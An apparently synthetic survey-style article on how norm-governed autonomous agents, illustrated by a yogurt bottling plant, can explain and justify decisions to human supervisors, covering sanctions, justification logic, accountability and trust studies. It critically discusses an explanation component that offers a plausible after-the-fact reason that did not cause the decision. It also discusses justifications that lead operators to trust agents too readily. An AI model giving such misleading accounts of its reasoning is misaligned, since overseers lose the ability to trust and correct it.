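# Explaining the rule-governed decisions of autonomous agents to human supervisors

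## Rules, autonomous agents and human supervisors

An autonomous agent is a computer program, often controlling a machine, that pursues goals and chooses its own actions. When engineers want several agents to run a production line but cannot foresee every situation the agents will meet, they can give them written rules about what they must, must not and may do. Usually a human supervisor, called an operator in a plant, monitors the agents and can approve, correct or stop them. When an agent does something unexpected, the supervisor needs to know why. Sensor readings are only part of the explanation, because the same reading can lead to opposite decisions under different rules. A normative explanation cites both the facts and the rules, or norms, that bear on a decision.

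Several research fields address parts of the problem. Research on normative multi-agent systems covers groups of programs that act under rules, and deontic logic formalizes obligation and permission. Explainable planning tries to make a program's choice of actions understandable. Human factors research examines how people work with machines.

### Agents and norms

Factory agents tend to have narrow jobs. One might decide how long to hold a single valve open, while another assigns orders to the filling stations. They exchange messages to divide up the tasks, and together they form a multi-agent system.

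Many such agents follow a design called BDI, for beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues explain in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* that a BDI agent has beliefs about the world and itself, goals (the desires) and a library of plans. Each plan is labelled with the goal it serves and has a condition that the agent tests before using it. An adopted plan is an intention. For example, a valve agent might believe that residue has narrowed its valve and have the goal of filling the bottle correctly. It has one plan for a clean valve and another, with a longer opening time, for a dirty one, and it selects the second because of its belief about the residue. The terms come from psychology, but a belief here is a stored data item and a plan is a piece of code. Anyone with access to the program can look up which belief satisfied which condition, which makes BDI agents convenient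 to explain.

A norm is an explicit rule about what an agent must, must not or may do, which the agent may be able to break. Winikoff and colleagues exclude the unwritten customs that the word also covers in everyday speech, because the norms of a multi-agent system are normally stated and engineered into it. They write each norm in five parts: whom it binds, the "must", "must not" or "may", the action or state it concerns, the condition under which it applies, and the consequence of breaking it. For example, a norm for a bottling line could be that a filling station (whom it binds) must bring the bottle's contents within tolerance (the state) whenever it has accepted an order (the condition), or else lose later orders (the consequence).

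Norms of this sort are regulative, meaning that they oblige, prohibit or permit. The rule about tolerance is an obligation, and a rule against opening the valve with no bottle beneath it is a prohibition. A violation occurs when an agent does not fulfil an obligation, as with a half-empty bottle, or when a prohibited state or action occurs, as with liquid running onto the conveyor. An agent cannot violate a permission, so some designs leave permissions out, but they still matter as exceptions. For example, if a station may flush its valve with water between orders, opening the valve with no bottle beneath it is not a violation during the flush.

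The "or else" is a sanction, a consequence attached to breaking or keeping a norm. A sanction can be a reward as well as a punishment. For example, a plant could reward a station for a run of accurate fills by sending it the next order first.

Constitutive norms have the form "X counts as Y in context C", a formula that Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, take from the philosopher John Searle. Their example is a society in which a fenced field counts as property, so that a single ban on trespassing covers every fenced field. If the society later decides that fields by the river are not property, even when fenced, the ban doesn't have to change. In a bottling plant, a bottle outside the tolerance range might count as a misfill. Sanctions can then refer to misfills, and when a customer wants a tighter tolerance, the engineers change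 one definition. The measured volume is what Searle called a brute fact, whereas "misfill" exists only within the plant's rules. An operator who doubts a decision can therefore check both whether the sensor misread the volume and whether the definition is out of date.

All of this assumes that somebody designed the agent's reasoning and knows how a rule enters into it. Agents built on large language models do not fit this assumption well. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the norms are ordinary sentences in the prompts of competing agents. These agents can report one another, and the simplest enforcement mechanism removes every agent that another one reports. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the definitions from normative multi-agent systems, which hold for BDI agents, cannot carry over to language models because the researcher may not know what mechanism operates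 inside them.

### Preventing violations and reacting to them

A designer can put a norm into effect by regimentation, which makes violation impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves violation possible but specifies a reaction to it. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, illustrate the difference with chess. A chess program accepts only legal moves, so nobody can slide a rook diagonally. A player at a physical board can, so a referee has to notice the move and order the player to take it back. Enforcement therefore needs further norms that oblige someone to check for violations and specify the reaction. On a bottling line, an interlock that holds the valve shut until a bottle is in place regiments a prohibition. Withdrawing orders from a station after repeated bad fills enforces an obligation.

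Many norms cannot be regimented. In a chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), Tina Balke and colleagues observe that a barrier can stop a forbidden act, whereas regimenting an obligation would require forcing an autonomous agent to act. They add that even a metro ticket gate only makes fare-dodging rare, since a passenger can break through it. According to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), when a norm concerns the state of the world, a system can refuse to execute a bad command but cannot rule out the bad state. The volume in a bottle is such a state, because software can reject an absurd opening time for a valve but cannot ensure that the right amount of liquid flows through a valve that residue has half closed.

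Sometimes a designer could prevent violations but would do better not to. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that completes a delivery only after the addressee has opened the parcel and confirmed that the contents are intact. No damaged goods would get through, but the post would become slow and tiresome for everybody. Winikoff and colleagues value norms because an agent can knowingly break one when following it would do more harm, as people did when they left home during a complete COVID lockdown to see their families.

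Whether a norm is regimented or enforced determines what there is to explain, because an agent's reasons can explain its action only if it could have acted otherwise. Grossi and colleagues write that, to the agent, a regimented norm "is just a fact". If an operator asks why a valve stays shut, the answer describes an interlock, and the reasons for it are those of the engineer who installed it, since the agent made no decision. Under enforcement, the agent can comply or not, and it may weigh the norm against its goal. Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, define autonomy in these terms: regulation can influence an agent's deliberation but cannot control it. Whoever reacts to a violation also makes decisions that can be explained: whether the event was a violation, how serious it was and which sanction fits.

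### The supervisor's job

A supervisor typically watches several agents and has nothing to do while all goes well. When something looks wrong, the supervisor has to notice it, find out which agent or machine is causing it and what will happen if nobody steps in, and then decide whether to leave the agents alone, correct them or stop them. There is often little time for this because the line keeps running. The supervisor can do harm either by overruling an agent that was right or by trusting one that was wrong and letting bad bottles through.

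When agents handle more problems themselves, human supervisors' work changes but does not disappear. In their slides *A Normative Agent-Centric Approach to Regulate Manufacturing Process*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) say that designers in present-day manufacturing must prescribe every exception in advance and that people must intervene by hand to recover from unexpected events. They propose agents that regulate themselves under norms as a remedy. If the remedy works, the cases that still reach a supervisor will be those the agents could not settle, and the supervisor will not know what led up to them, having had no reason to follow the events.

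### The myJoghurt plant

The myJoghurt demonstrator is a network of laboratory plants at several German institutions, built to show how separate production sites can work together automatically. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) describes scenarios that run without manual intervention, and notes that the demonstration does not need real yogurt. The central plant is in Garching, near Munich. EFFRA's *Hybrid Process Model (HPM)*, an entry in a European catalogue of factory research, lists a grid of conveyors and switches, a bottle store with a five-axis robot, a workstation that heats and circulates liquids, and two filling stations.

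Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, used this plant as a case study for agents that sanction one another. The work belongs to a French project that aims, in the words of its coordinator Nardin (2022), in *Normative Artificial Intelligence for regulating MANufacturing*, for agents that "transparently and intelligibly express their decisions" to a human operator. Four types of agent run the filling:

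- The bottle agent takes a customer's order, with the type and amount of liquid, and passes it to the plant agent.
- The plant agent negotiates with the unit agents and assigns the order to one that is available.
- A unit agent runs a filling station, with its container of liquid and its valve.
- A valve agent estimates how fast the liquid will flow, given its type and any clogging, and sets how long the valve stays open.

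The valve agent's estimate is the weak point because liquids differ and residue builds up. An agent with an outdated belief about the valve will fill bottles wrongly even while following its plan exactly. The relevant norm requires each bottle to contain the liquid ordered, in a volume within a specified tolerance range. After every fill, the enforcing agents record whether the bottle complied and how far it was off. They also keep a history that covers the frequency of violations, the effect of earlier sanctions and an "image", a running assessment of an agent from direct experience of its work. They use these records to choose among five sanctions.

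| Sanction | Applied by | Applied to | What happens | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Unit agent | Valve agent | The valve agent adjusts its estimate of the flow rate | The image is below a threshold |
| S2 | Unit agent | Valve agent | The valve starts its self-cleaning procedure | Three violations in a row |
| S3 | Plant agent | Unit agent | The plant agent adjusts the unit agent's image | The image is below a threshold |
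| S4 | Plant agent | Unit agent | The plant agent stops considering the station for further orders | Five violations in a row |
| S5 | Plant agent | Unit agent | The plant agent requires a manual repair of the filling station | Five violations in a row |

Yan and colleagues describe all five sanctions as punishments, though S1 and S2 look more like maintenance. The sanctions grow more severe as misses accumulate. A station with a poor record has its estimate corrected, and one that misses three times in a row is cleaned. After five misses in a row, the station gets no more orders (S4) and a person has to repair it (S5). S5 is the only sanction that involves someone outside the system, a human operator. It is classed as temporary, whereas S4 is permanent.

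Enforcement is decentralised. Unit agents check valve agents, the plant agent checks unit agents, and each enforcer has its own norms and record of past sanctions. An operator who wants a full explanation of a shutdown may have to combine information from two agents.

The plant agent had less choice than the general theory of enforcement would suggest. Yan and colleagues assume that the component that carries out sanctions always obeys the one that selects them, and after a fifth violation the triggers leave little to decide. Grossi and colleagues expected similarly reliable enforcement in artificial systems, where designers program the enforcers and can count on them to react. The valve agent, too, only misjudges a flow rather than defying the norm. Only the measurements, the classification of each bottle and the count could have come out differently, so an explanation would have to start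 with them. The case study was implemented as a working program, but the trial on the physical plant was left to future work.

In this example, which uses invented figures, an order allows between 190 and 210 ml per bottle. One of the two stations has missed that range four times in a row, and cleaning it after the third miss has not helped. The fifth bottle comes out at 183 ml. The plant agent takes the station off its list, sends the remaining orders to the other one and asks the operator for a manual repair. The operator, returning from elsewhere on the line, finds an idle station that looks sound. The valve may be blocked and need repair. But the flow estimate may be wrong for this liquid, or the level sensor may be misreading. In either case, dismantling the valve would waste an hour, and the next five bottles would also fail. Before starting the repair, the operator wants to know why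 the plant agent stopped this station.

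## Explaining a decision and justifying it

An operator who asks why the plant agent stopped the filling station could get four kinds of answer:

- A cause is anything that brought the decision about. The level sensor sent a reading of 183 ml, a counter went from four to five, and the program ran the instructions attached to five. Dirt on the sensor could also be a cause, although the agent has no information about it.
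- The agent's own reason is the information on which it based the decision, whether or not that information is true. The plant agent's reason was that the station had misfilled five bottles in a row. If the sensor misread the last bottle, this was still the agent's reason, but a false one.
- A justification consists of reasons why the decision was right or acceptable. The customer is entitled to bottles within tolerance, the rules withdraw a station after five misfills, and the other station can finish the order.
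- An account comes from someone who has to answer for the decision. The plant agent can report its count, but only the engineer who chose five as the limit can defend that choice.

Knowing what caused a decision helps the operator find a fault, and knowing the agent's reasons helps the operator predict what it will do next. A justification helps the operator judge whether to let the decision stand. If the rule itself needs changing, the operator has to find whoever is responsible for it.

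Philosophers call the information an agent acts on its motivating reason. Normative reasons are the facts that actually count for or against an action. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply both terms to software. They call a piece of information a program's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, so the term does not imply that the program is aware of anything.

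### Explanations that do not justify

*Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (Letia and Groza, 2013) describes a firm that misses a promised delivery deadline. If the firm says that its supplier has not sent the parts, it explains the delay but doesn't show that it was entitled to be late. The supplier may never have been obliged to send the parts, or the firm may not have paid for them on time. If the firm says instead that an emergency prevents delivery, it offers a justification, because "emergency" is a normative concept. A constitutive norm, as described in the previous section, determines which events count as emergencies. But the customer still doesn't know what happened, and may want an explanation as well.

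Letia and Groza turn this into a logic. They write t : F when t justifies the statement F, and t ◁ F when t only explains it. Suppose that s supports the step from F to G, and t supports F. Combining them gives s·t, which supports G:

- If s : (F → G) and t : F, then s·t : G.
- If s or t only explains, then s·t ◁ G.

On the bottling line, F could be "this station has misfilled five bottles in a row" and G could be "this station must stop". The plant's rules justify the step from F to G, so if a record from a properly checked sensor justifies F, the stop is justified too. But if the only support for F is a plausible story about residue in the valve, the stop is explained but not justified, even if the rule is clear.

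The logic also lets an agent ask for an explanation of a justification, but not for a justification of an explanation. Letia and Groza give the example of a hotel guest who arrives at noon, two hours before check-in, and hears that no room is clean yet. The guest can explain this by a shortage of staff, and the shortage by the hotel's wish to save money. Each explanation helps the guest understand the situation without strengthening the hotel's right to refuse.

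Letia and Groza then define agents by what they will accept. The least demanding accepts any explanation, a rigorous one accepts only justifications, and the most demanding wants both. A cautious agent accepts a statement if it has a justification for it and no valid explanation that supports the opposite. This would be a sensible policy for the operator, who could accept the stop if the rules justify it and nothing, such as a change of liquid that morning, suggests a false alarm. Letia and Groza also treat norms as fixed at a given moment and known to everyone, so in their logic a new justification never defeats an old one. This assumption fits a plant less well, because an operator may be working from a rule that the engineers have since replaced.

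Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, describes the difference between explaining and justifying a decision in terms of how the agent is designed. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society, including informal customs, as far as possible. A system with justified agency does both and explains its activities in terms of those norms. A self-driving car that reports choosing a route because it had few traffic lights shows explainable agency. Langley's human example of a normative explanation is a pedestrian who says he took an indirect path to avoid walking across a neighbour's lawn.

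Langley hypothesizes that an agent with the first two abilities will need no further machinery to justify itself, because designers can encode norms in much the same way as goals. To test this, researchers would build each ability separately, merge them and see whether the combined agent gives acceptable normative explanations. Langley allows that norms may need richer explanations than goals do. Even if the hypothesis holds, an agent with justified agency can make an unjustified decision. Justified agency requires the agent to follow norms and cite them, but the norms may be bad and the agent may have its facts wrong.

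### Giving an account

Unlike an explanation or a justification, which a plant can simply display on a screen, an account requires two parties, one of whom has the right to question the other. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on law, politics, management and other fields to describe how this works. First, the account-giver reports what it did. The account-taker then asks questions, which the account-giver answers while defending its conduct. Finally, the account-taker reaches a judgment and may impose a remedy, such as correcting the error, paying compensation, punishing someone or changing procedures to keep the failure from recurring.

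Cranefield and Oren ask what a software agent would need in order to give and demand accounts itself, whereas much computing research treats software as something that people must account for. In their fictional example, a human operator supervises robots and drones after an earthquake. A ground robot carrying supplies takes a detour to make way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that is not on its map and arrives hours late, while the condition of the wounded worsens. The operator asks the robot why it did not take the direct route, and then why it did not request a mapping flight. It replies that a norm allows such a request only if the mission has a priority above 5 and the map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour and sends a large drone with the supplies.

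The operator also tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later several of them stop working, and the operator's superior finds that the operator never consulted a technician. A supervisor may therefore have to account for their own decisions as well as ask agents to account for theirs. The example shows what an accountable agent could contribute, though Cranefield and Oren present it as an illustration, not a working system.

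### Hard cases

An agent can comply with a norm by accident. Suppose a valve agent believes that a new liquid is thinner than it is, and so opens the valve too briefly. The valve is worn and lets more through than the agent expects, so the errors cancel out and the bottle contains 200 ml. There is no violation to sanction, but the agent chose the opening time because of a false belief. Telling the operator that the agent met the tolerance norm would be true but would hide this problem. Baum and colleagues say that a system works well if it responds to facts that really favour its output, so that its good results don't depend on luck. Here, the agent will underfill bottles once someone replaces the worn valve.

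An agent can also correctly follow a bad rule. Suppose the customer has agreed to accept bottles from 180 ml upwards, but nobody has updated the definition of a misfill. The plant agent measures 183 ml, counts a fifth misfill and stops the station. It has followed its norms and can cite them, as Langley requires, but the stop was pointless. The robot that could not request a mapping flight was in a similar position. In such cases, repeating the rule to the supervisor does not justify the decision, because the rule itself needs justifying. The operator needs that justification from the person who maintains the rule.

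In Langley's main example, a driver breaks traffic laws while taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and drives on the sidewalk, but takes care not to hit other cars. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger and that this mattered more than traffic law. His reason is also his justification. A filling station could have a similar justification if it relieved dangerous pressure in its container by opening the valve with no bottle beneath it. That would still be a violation, with liquid spilled on the conveyor, and the record should show it. A justification is different from an excuse. If the station opened its valve because a faulty sensor reported a bottle, the spill would be wrong, but the station would have an excuse. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* groups justifications and excuses together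 as "social accounts", statements that bridge the gap between what people expected and what happened.

The last case is a good reason supplied after the fact. Suppose a bug makes the plant agent stop a station after three misfills instead of five. When the operator asks why, a component that writes explanations searches the logs, finds that the station's heater is overdue for inspection and gives that as the reason. The overdue inspection may well justify keeping the station off, but it didn't influence the agent, which would also have stopped a station with a new heater. An operator who believes the answer will inspect the heater, restart the station and leave the bug in place. Langley rejects such rationalisations, however plausible, and wants agents to record, as they decide, the alternatives they consider and their reasons for choosing among them. Checking whether a stated reason caused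 a decision requires separate tests.

### Why a responsible supervisor needs reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that people often need to know a program's reasons if they are to be responsible for decisions made with its help. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a program that ranks job applicants. The program gives a low rank to April, a Black woman.

Baum and colleagues start from the premise that when the stakes are high, someone should be morally responsible for the decision, so that it would be fitting to praise or blame them for it. People who can be blamed have an incentive to take care, and April should be able to demand that somebody acknowledge the wrong and make amends. One objection is that April only needs someone who can state the reasons for the decision and regret it. Baum and colleagues reply that this would help, but that a victim of discrimination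 should also be able to resent someone fittingly and call for moral sanctions. They admit that this is open to debate, and they accept that nobody need be responsible for something as minor as a film recommendation. The same is probably true of a slightly underfilled bottle, but not of a contaminated one.

Their next premise is that the responsible person often has to be the one who makes the individual decision. One objection is that April could blame the developers, or the manager who bought the program. Baum and colleagues reply that with so many people involved, it can be hard to trace responsibility to any of them. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output. The developers may even have built the least biased program possible, in which case they did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that full automation may be better when there is no time to hand a decision over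 to a person. They also focus on people who approve a recommendation before it takes effect, and say that the argument extends to many, but not all, of those who watch a system and can step in. The bottling operator is in both positions, because the plant agent withdraws the station on its own but the repair requires the operator's approval.

The next premise is that people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the relevant description. Someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the electrocution. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if he has good reason to trust the program and no explanation of its ranking, he cannot know that he is discriminating against her.

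Herbert could perhaps side with whichever of the two, himself or the program, has been right more often. Baum and colleagues grant that this sometimes works. But the two records may be equally good, and in hiring it is hard to establish which of them was right. Even if the two usually agree, the program can improve his decisions only when its recommendation differs from his judgment. In those cases he cannot tell whether the recommendation reflects something he missed or a bias in the program, so either choice would be arbitrary.

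The final premise is that reasons serve this purpose better than other explanations do. One alternative is to tell Herbert what would have changed the result, for example that the program would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. Baum and colleagues object that this leaves the role of the bribe unclear. The program may have counted it as evidence against April's character, or it may only have stopped counting her Yale degree in her favour. Herbert could agree with one of these but not the other. An explanation in terms of reasons would show him what role each fact played and how much weight it had.

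A more basic objection to this premise is that programs have no reasons. Baum and colleagues answer with their functional definition. If nobody can read a program's inner workings, they suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases and taking the reasons from the model. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, also defend talk of a system's reasons, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. However, the simpler model's reasons may not be those of the original program. Agents that run on written rules largely avoid this problem, because an engineer can look up the rule that the agent applied.

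Knowing the plant agent's reasons would let the operator work out why they disagree about the idle station. The operator may dispute a fact, such as whether the fifth bottle contained 183 ml, or may accept the facts but think that five misfills just after a change of liquid call for a new flow estimate and not a repair. Baum and colleagues call the first a disagreement of fact and the second a disagreement of relation.

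The argument leaves open whether responsibility is possible without reasons. Baum and colleagues say that other explanations could enable it if people interpret them properly, and an experienced operator might reconstruct the agent's reasons from a sensor log. The operator also needs to know some of the causes, because the agent's reason may be false and only checking the sensor would reveal that. The argument does establish that an operator who is to be responsible for dismantling a valve needs the reasons before starting. Cranefield and Oren's accounts come after something has gone wrong, which is early enough to improve the rules but too late for that operator.

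### Whether justifications preserve trust

Several experiments have tested how people react when a robot explains or justifies something it did wrong, with mixed results. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) treats a justification as an appeal to a norm that takes priority over the one the robot broke. It cites earlier work in which robots' justifications restored trust and reduced blame after other kinds of norm violation. In its own study, participants tried to justify deception by robots. When a robot hid something about itself, they offered the fewest justifications and were the most likely to say that someone besides the robot was involved. For some violations, then, people struggle to find a norm that would excuse the robot. Kasenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, found that participants trusted a robot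 more when it cited its norms than in one of two comparison conditions.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (Kox et al., 2025) came closer to comparing a justification with a bare explanation. Participants carried out a simulated military mission on a computer with a robot or virtual human partner that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants repeatedly rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. Admitting the error repaired all three ratings, while the explanation that cited the mission repaired only the rating of ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human.

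This fits poorly with the view that justifications protect trust better. The partner who put the mission first offered a justification of sorts, but did worse than the one who admitted a mistake. Participants may not have shared the priority that the justification revealed, and a partner who accepts a risk to them once may do so again. If so, a justification helps only when the listener agrees with the ranking of norms behind it. An operator might forgive a station that spilled liquid to prevent an explosion, but not one that sent out underfilled bottles to keep up its speed.

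In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot teammate in a firefighting game declined to help the player immediately. Among participants who heard an explanation, trust recovered to an average slightly below its level before the refusal, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment ended too soon to show whether trust would also have recovered without an explanation.

Other studies found that how a robot explains itself matters little, or that compensation works better than explanation. Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, had a robot explain morally ambiguous behaviour in five ways, such as calling it good, logical or normal. When participants watched the robot on video, the choice of explanation did not significantly affect their trust or their judgments of the robot's morality. When the robot was in the same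 room, the effects were still small, but for one type of behaviour participants held it less responsible when it appealed to what is normal. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after both moral and performance failures, and found that compensation worked best.

A justification can also backfire. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, revisited earlier experiments in which a robot or a person offered people a cookie along with two dollars. Offers this generous make people suspect hidden risks or bad intentions. The robot justified its offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun and colleagues found that this justification, which was implausible for a robot, lowered trust and made people less willing to accept.

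All these experiments measured how people judged the robot, not whether it deserved their trust. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, warn that if a robot is good at repairing trust but cannot do the task any better, people are likely to trust it when they should not. A justification adds another danger, because a sound norm can make people less likely to question the facts. Suppose the plant agent tells the operator that it stopped the station to protect customers from underfilled bottles. No one would object to that aim, but if the level sensor misread full bottles as underfilled, an operator who approves the stop will take apart a working valve.

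In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decision-making, many participants who received advice from a robot questioned its moral understanding, and none reported following it blindly. Those who followed the advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. This is only partly reassuring, because a persuasive justification could supply such a reason. An operator who already cares about underfilled bottles may adopt the agent's justification as their own without checking the sensor.

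## What makes an explanation understandable to an operator

An understandable explanation answers the operator's question, selects a few causes, uses the operator's vocabulary, has the right level of detail, comes in time and shows what the operator can do next. The plant agent could report its true reason for stopping the filling station without helping the operator understand the stop. The report might answer a question the operator did not have, list the reason among fifty log entries, use the programmer's names for things, or arrive after someone has already dismantled the valve. Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place or make them worse.

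Several items on this list go back to Miller (2017), who surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller complained that computer scientists mostly followed their own intuitions about good explanations, although the people who understand a program best are badly placed to judge what helps anyone else. He found that people ask for comparisons, pick out a few causes in a biased way, find causes more convincing than probabilities, and fit an explanation to what the listener already believes. All four findings describe how people explain everyday events to one another. Later experiments with agents have produced mixed results on whether explaining in these ways also helps someone who supervises machines.

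### Answering the question asked

A "why" question usually contains a comparison, which the speaker may leave unsaid. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. When the operator asks why the plant agent stopped this station, the foil could be any of these:

- Cleaning it again. The rules prescribe cleaning after three misfills in a row, but withdrawal after five.
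- Stopping the other station. Only this one has misfilled five bottles in a row.
- Waiting until the order was complete. The rule takes effect at the fifth misfill, whether or not the order is finished.

The answer to a contrastive question is short because it leaves out whatever the two cases being compared have in common. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with observing that this makes such questions easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only how the cases differ, not every cause.

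The word "why" can also mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller takes from Daniel Dennett. Physics explains how planets come to be round, whereas ball bearings are round for a purpose. Likewise, the operator may be asking how the count reached five or what the limit of five is for.

An explanation can fail if it contrasts the agent's action with an alternative (the foil) that the operator did not have in mind. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) showed people explanations of a pancake-making robot's actions. One explanation was designed to answer why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred a longer explanation that included this fact. Winikoff suspects that tossing had not occurred to them, and recommends letting users state the foil.

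Some questions are about the combined effect of several agents' decisions. In *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues imagine an organisation whose productivity falls, without anyone intending it, because one operator postpones a task and a manager follows a new procedure. If the bottling operator asks why output has dropped since noon, every agent could explain its own actions correctly without answering the question.

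### Selecting a few causes

The operator expects an explanation to mention the unusual conditions that made the filling station stop: five misfills in a row and a cleaning that made no difference. The stop also depended on many ordinary conditions, such as the power being on, an order being in progress and the sensor sending a reading. Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car crash. The story was only a few paragraphs long but contained over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people would mention only a few.

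In the experiment that used this story, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to complete a sentence beginning "if only". In one version the victim, Mr Jones, had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left work early. Participants tended to change whichever of these was unusual. When they imagined being relatives of the other driver, a teenager on drugs, they more often changed something the teenager had done. Other experiments in Miller's review found that people favour causes that somebody could have controlled and, among these, causes that seem improper. For example, participants were more likely to blame a delay on a stop for a burger than on a visit to the character's parents.

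This suggests that people will readily accept a broken rule as an explanation, which is also a danger. Suppose the log shows that someone restarted the line that morning without a required second signature. The operator may focus on this easily avoidable breach, although a signature has no effect on how much liquid flows through a valve. If a designer copies the way people select explanations, the system's explanations will have the same biases.

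Miller found that people are dissatisfied with a statistical generalisation unless a causal explanation accompanies it, so "stations with this record usually have a blocked valve" would not satisfy the operator. But before working on the valve for an hour, the operator would benefit from knowing how often such a record has been caused by a bad sensor. People making a decision with practical consequences may need information that they would not miss in a conversation.

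### Beliefs, goals and preferences

To test which parts of a BDI agent's reasoning people want to hear about, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues asked 30 people to rate the usefulness and naturalness of explanations for 11 actions in cooking pancakes (*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, 2010). One method of explanation gave the goal that the action served, another the belief that made the action possible, and a third the next goal or action. Ten people rated each method.

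Explanations that named the goal did slightly better on average, but the best method depended on the action. For three of the actions, naming the next goal worked better. When participants composed their own explanations from the available elements, every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. Broekens and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a step in a fixed sequence should also give the condition that enabled the step.

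The same differences would arise on the bottling line. If a valve agent holds its valve open longer than usual, the goal of filling the bottle doesn't explain why, because every opening serves that goal. The operator needs to know that the agent believes residue has narrowed the valve. If a station flushes its valve between orders, it is more informative to give the station's next action, which is to fill bottles with a different liquid.

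An agent's beliefs and goals don't fully explain why it chose one plan when another would also have worked. The explanation also needs what the psychologist Bertram Malle calls a valuing, a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome. In software, a valuing is a stored preference between options. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a visiting academic, Jo, who can get poor free coffee from a kitchen, better coffee from his colleague Ann's office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. He goes to the shop because he has money, Ann is out, and he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

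In a survey, 109 participants ranked five explanations of such a choice. They favoured the one that combined preferences with beliefs and the one that stated a concrete preference, for example that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In two of the three groups, the vague claim that this was the best coffee available came last.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who normally walks or cycles home. Respondents again ranked five explanations. Including a preference multiplied the odds that they would favour an explanation by about 11, including a belief by about 2.3, and including a goal by about 1.7. Saying what the action prepared for, here that one needs a ticket to take the bus, cut the odds by about two thirds. Only the longest of the five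 explanations contained such a link, so its length may have put people off. That might explain why the result seems to conflict with the pancake study, where the next goal sometimes explained an action best.

A designer who simply followed these results might have the plant agent tell the operator that it prefers accurate filling to keeping both stations busy. That would be false, because the agent applied a limit of five and had no preference. The engineers who set the limit had that preference, and a true explanation would cite their rule. None of the explanations in these studies included a norm. The studies also measured what people liked, which may differ from what helps an operator decide.

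### The operator's vocabulary

Programs store information in a form that few operators can read. *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, describes a tool that answers questions from a recorded trace of a BDI agent's events. The developers of each application write a dictionary that turns expressions such as state(X) into phrases such as "the robot is in state X".

Koeman and colleagues tried this on the software for an unmanned aircraft that inspects oil rigs and has to choose a route between a rig's legs. One expression came out as "enact route2 with target t2", which is closer to English but helps only someone who knows which route is route 2. The software's developers thought the explanations would be useful to the aircraft's expert operators, but Koeman and colleagues had not yet tested them with any operators.

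Ordinary words can mislead too. A constitutive norm defines what "misfill" means in the plant, but a new operator might take it to mean a spill. "The last bottle held 183 ml and the minimum is 190 ml" is harder to misunderstand. It also lets the operator spot the mistake if the customer has agreed to a lower minimum that nobody has entered.

Different people need different vocabularies for the same decision. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, separate explanations for developers, designers and users. Their example is a domestic robot that fetches beer but refuses once its owner has reached a daily limit set by the Department of Health. The filling station would divide in the same way:

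| Level | Audience | Robot refuses a beer | Plant agent stops a station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developers | The program starts a reasoning cycle, lists the available plans, selects one and sends a message | The violation counter goes from four to five and the program selects the plan for withdrawing a station |
| Design | Designers | The robot drops the goal of bringing beer because no plan applies, and adopts a plan for handling the failure | The plant agent believes that the station has five violations in a row and forms the intention to withdraw it |
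| Domain | Users | The owner has reached the daily limit | Five bottles in a row fell outside 190–210 ml |

Each level has a set of events E, a function b that links each event to the lower-level events behind it, and a function ρ that gives the events that explain it. The levels must also agree with one another. Suppose that e′ explains e at one level, that d′ is one of the events behind e′, and that d is one of the events behind e. Then d′ must explain d at the level below:

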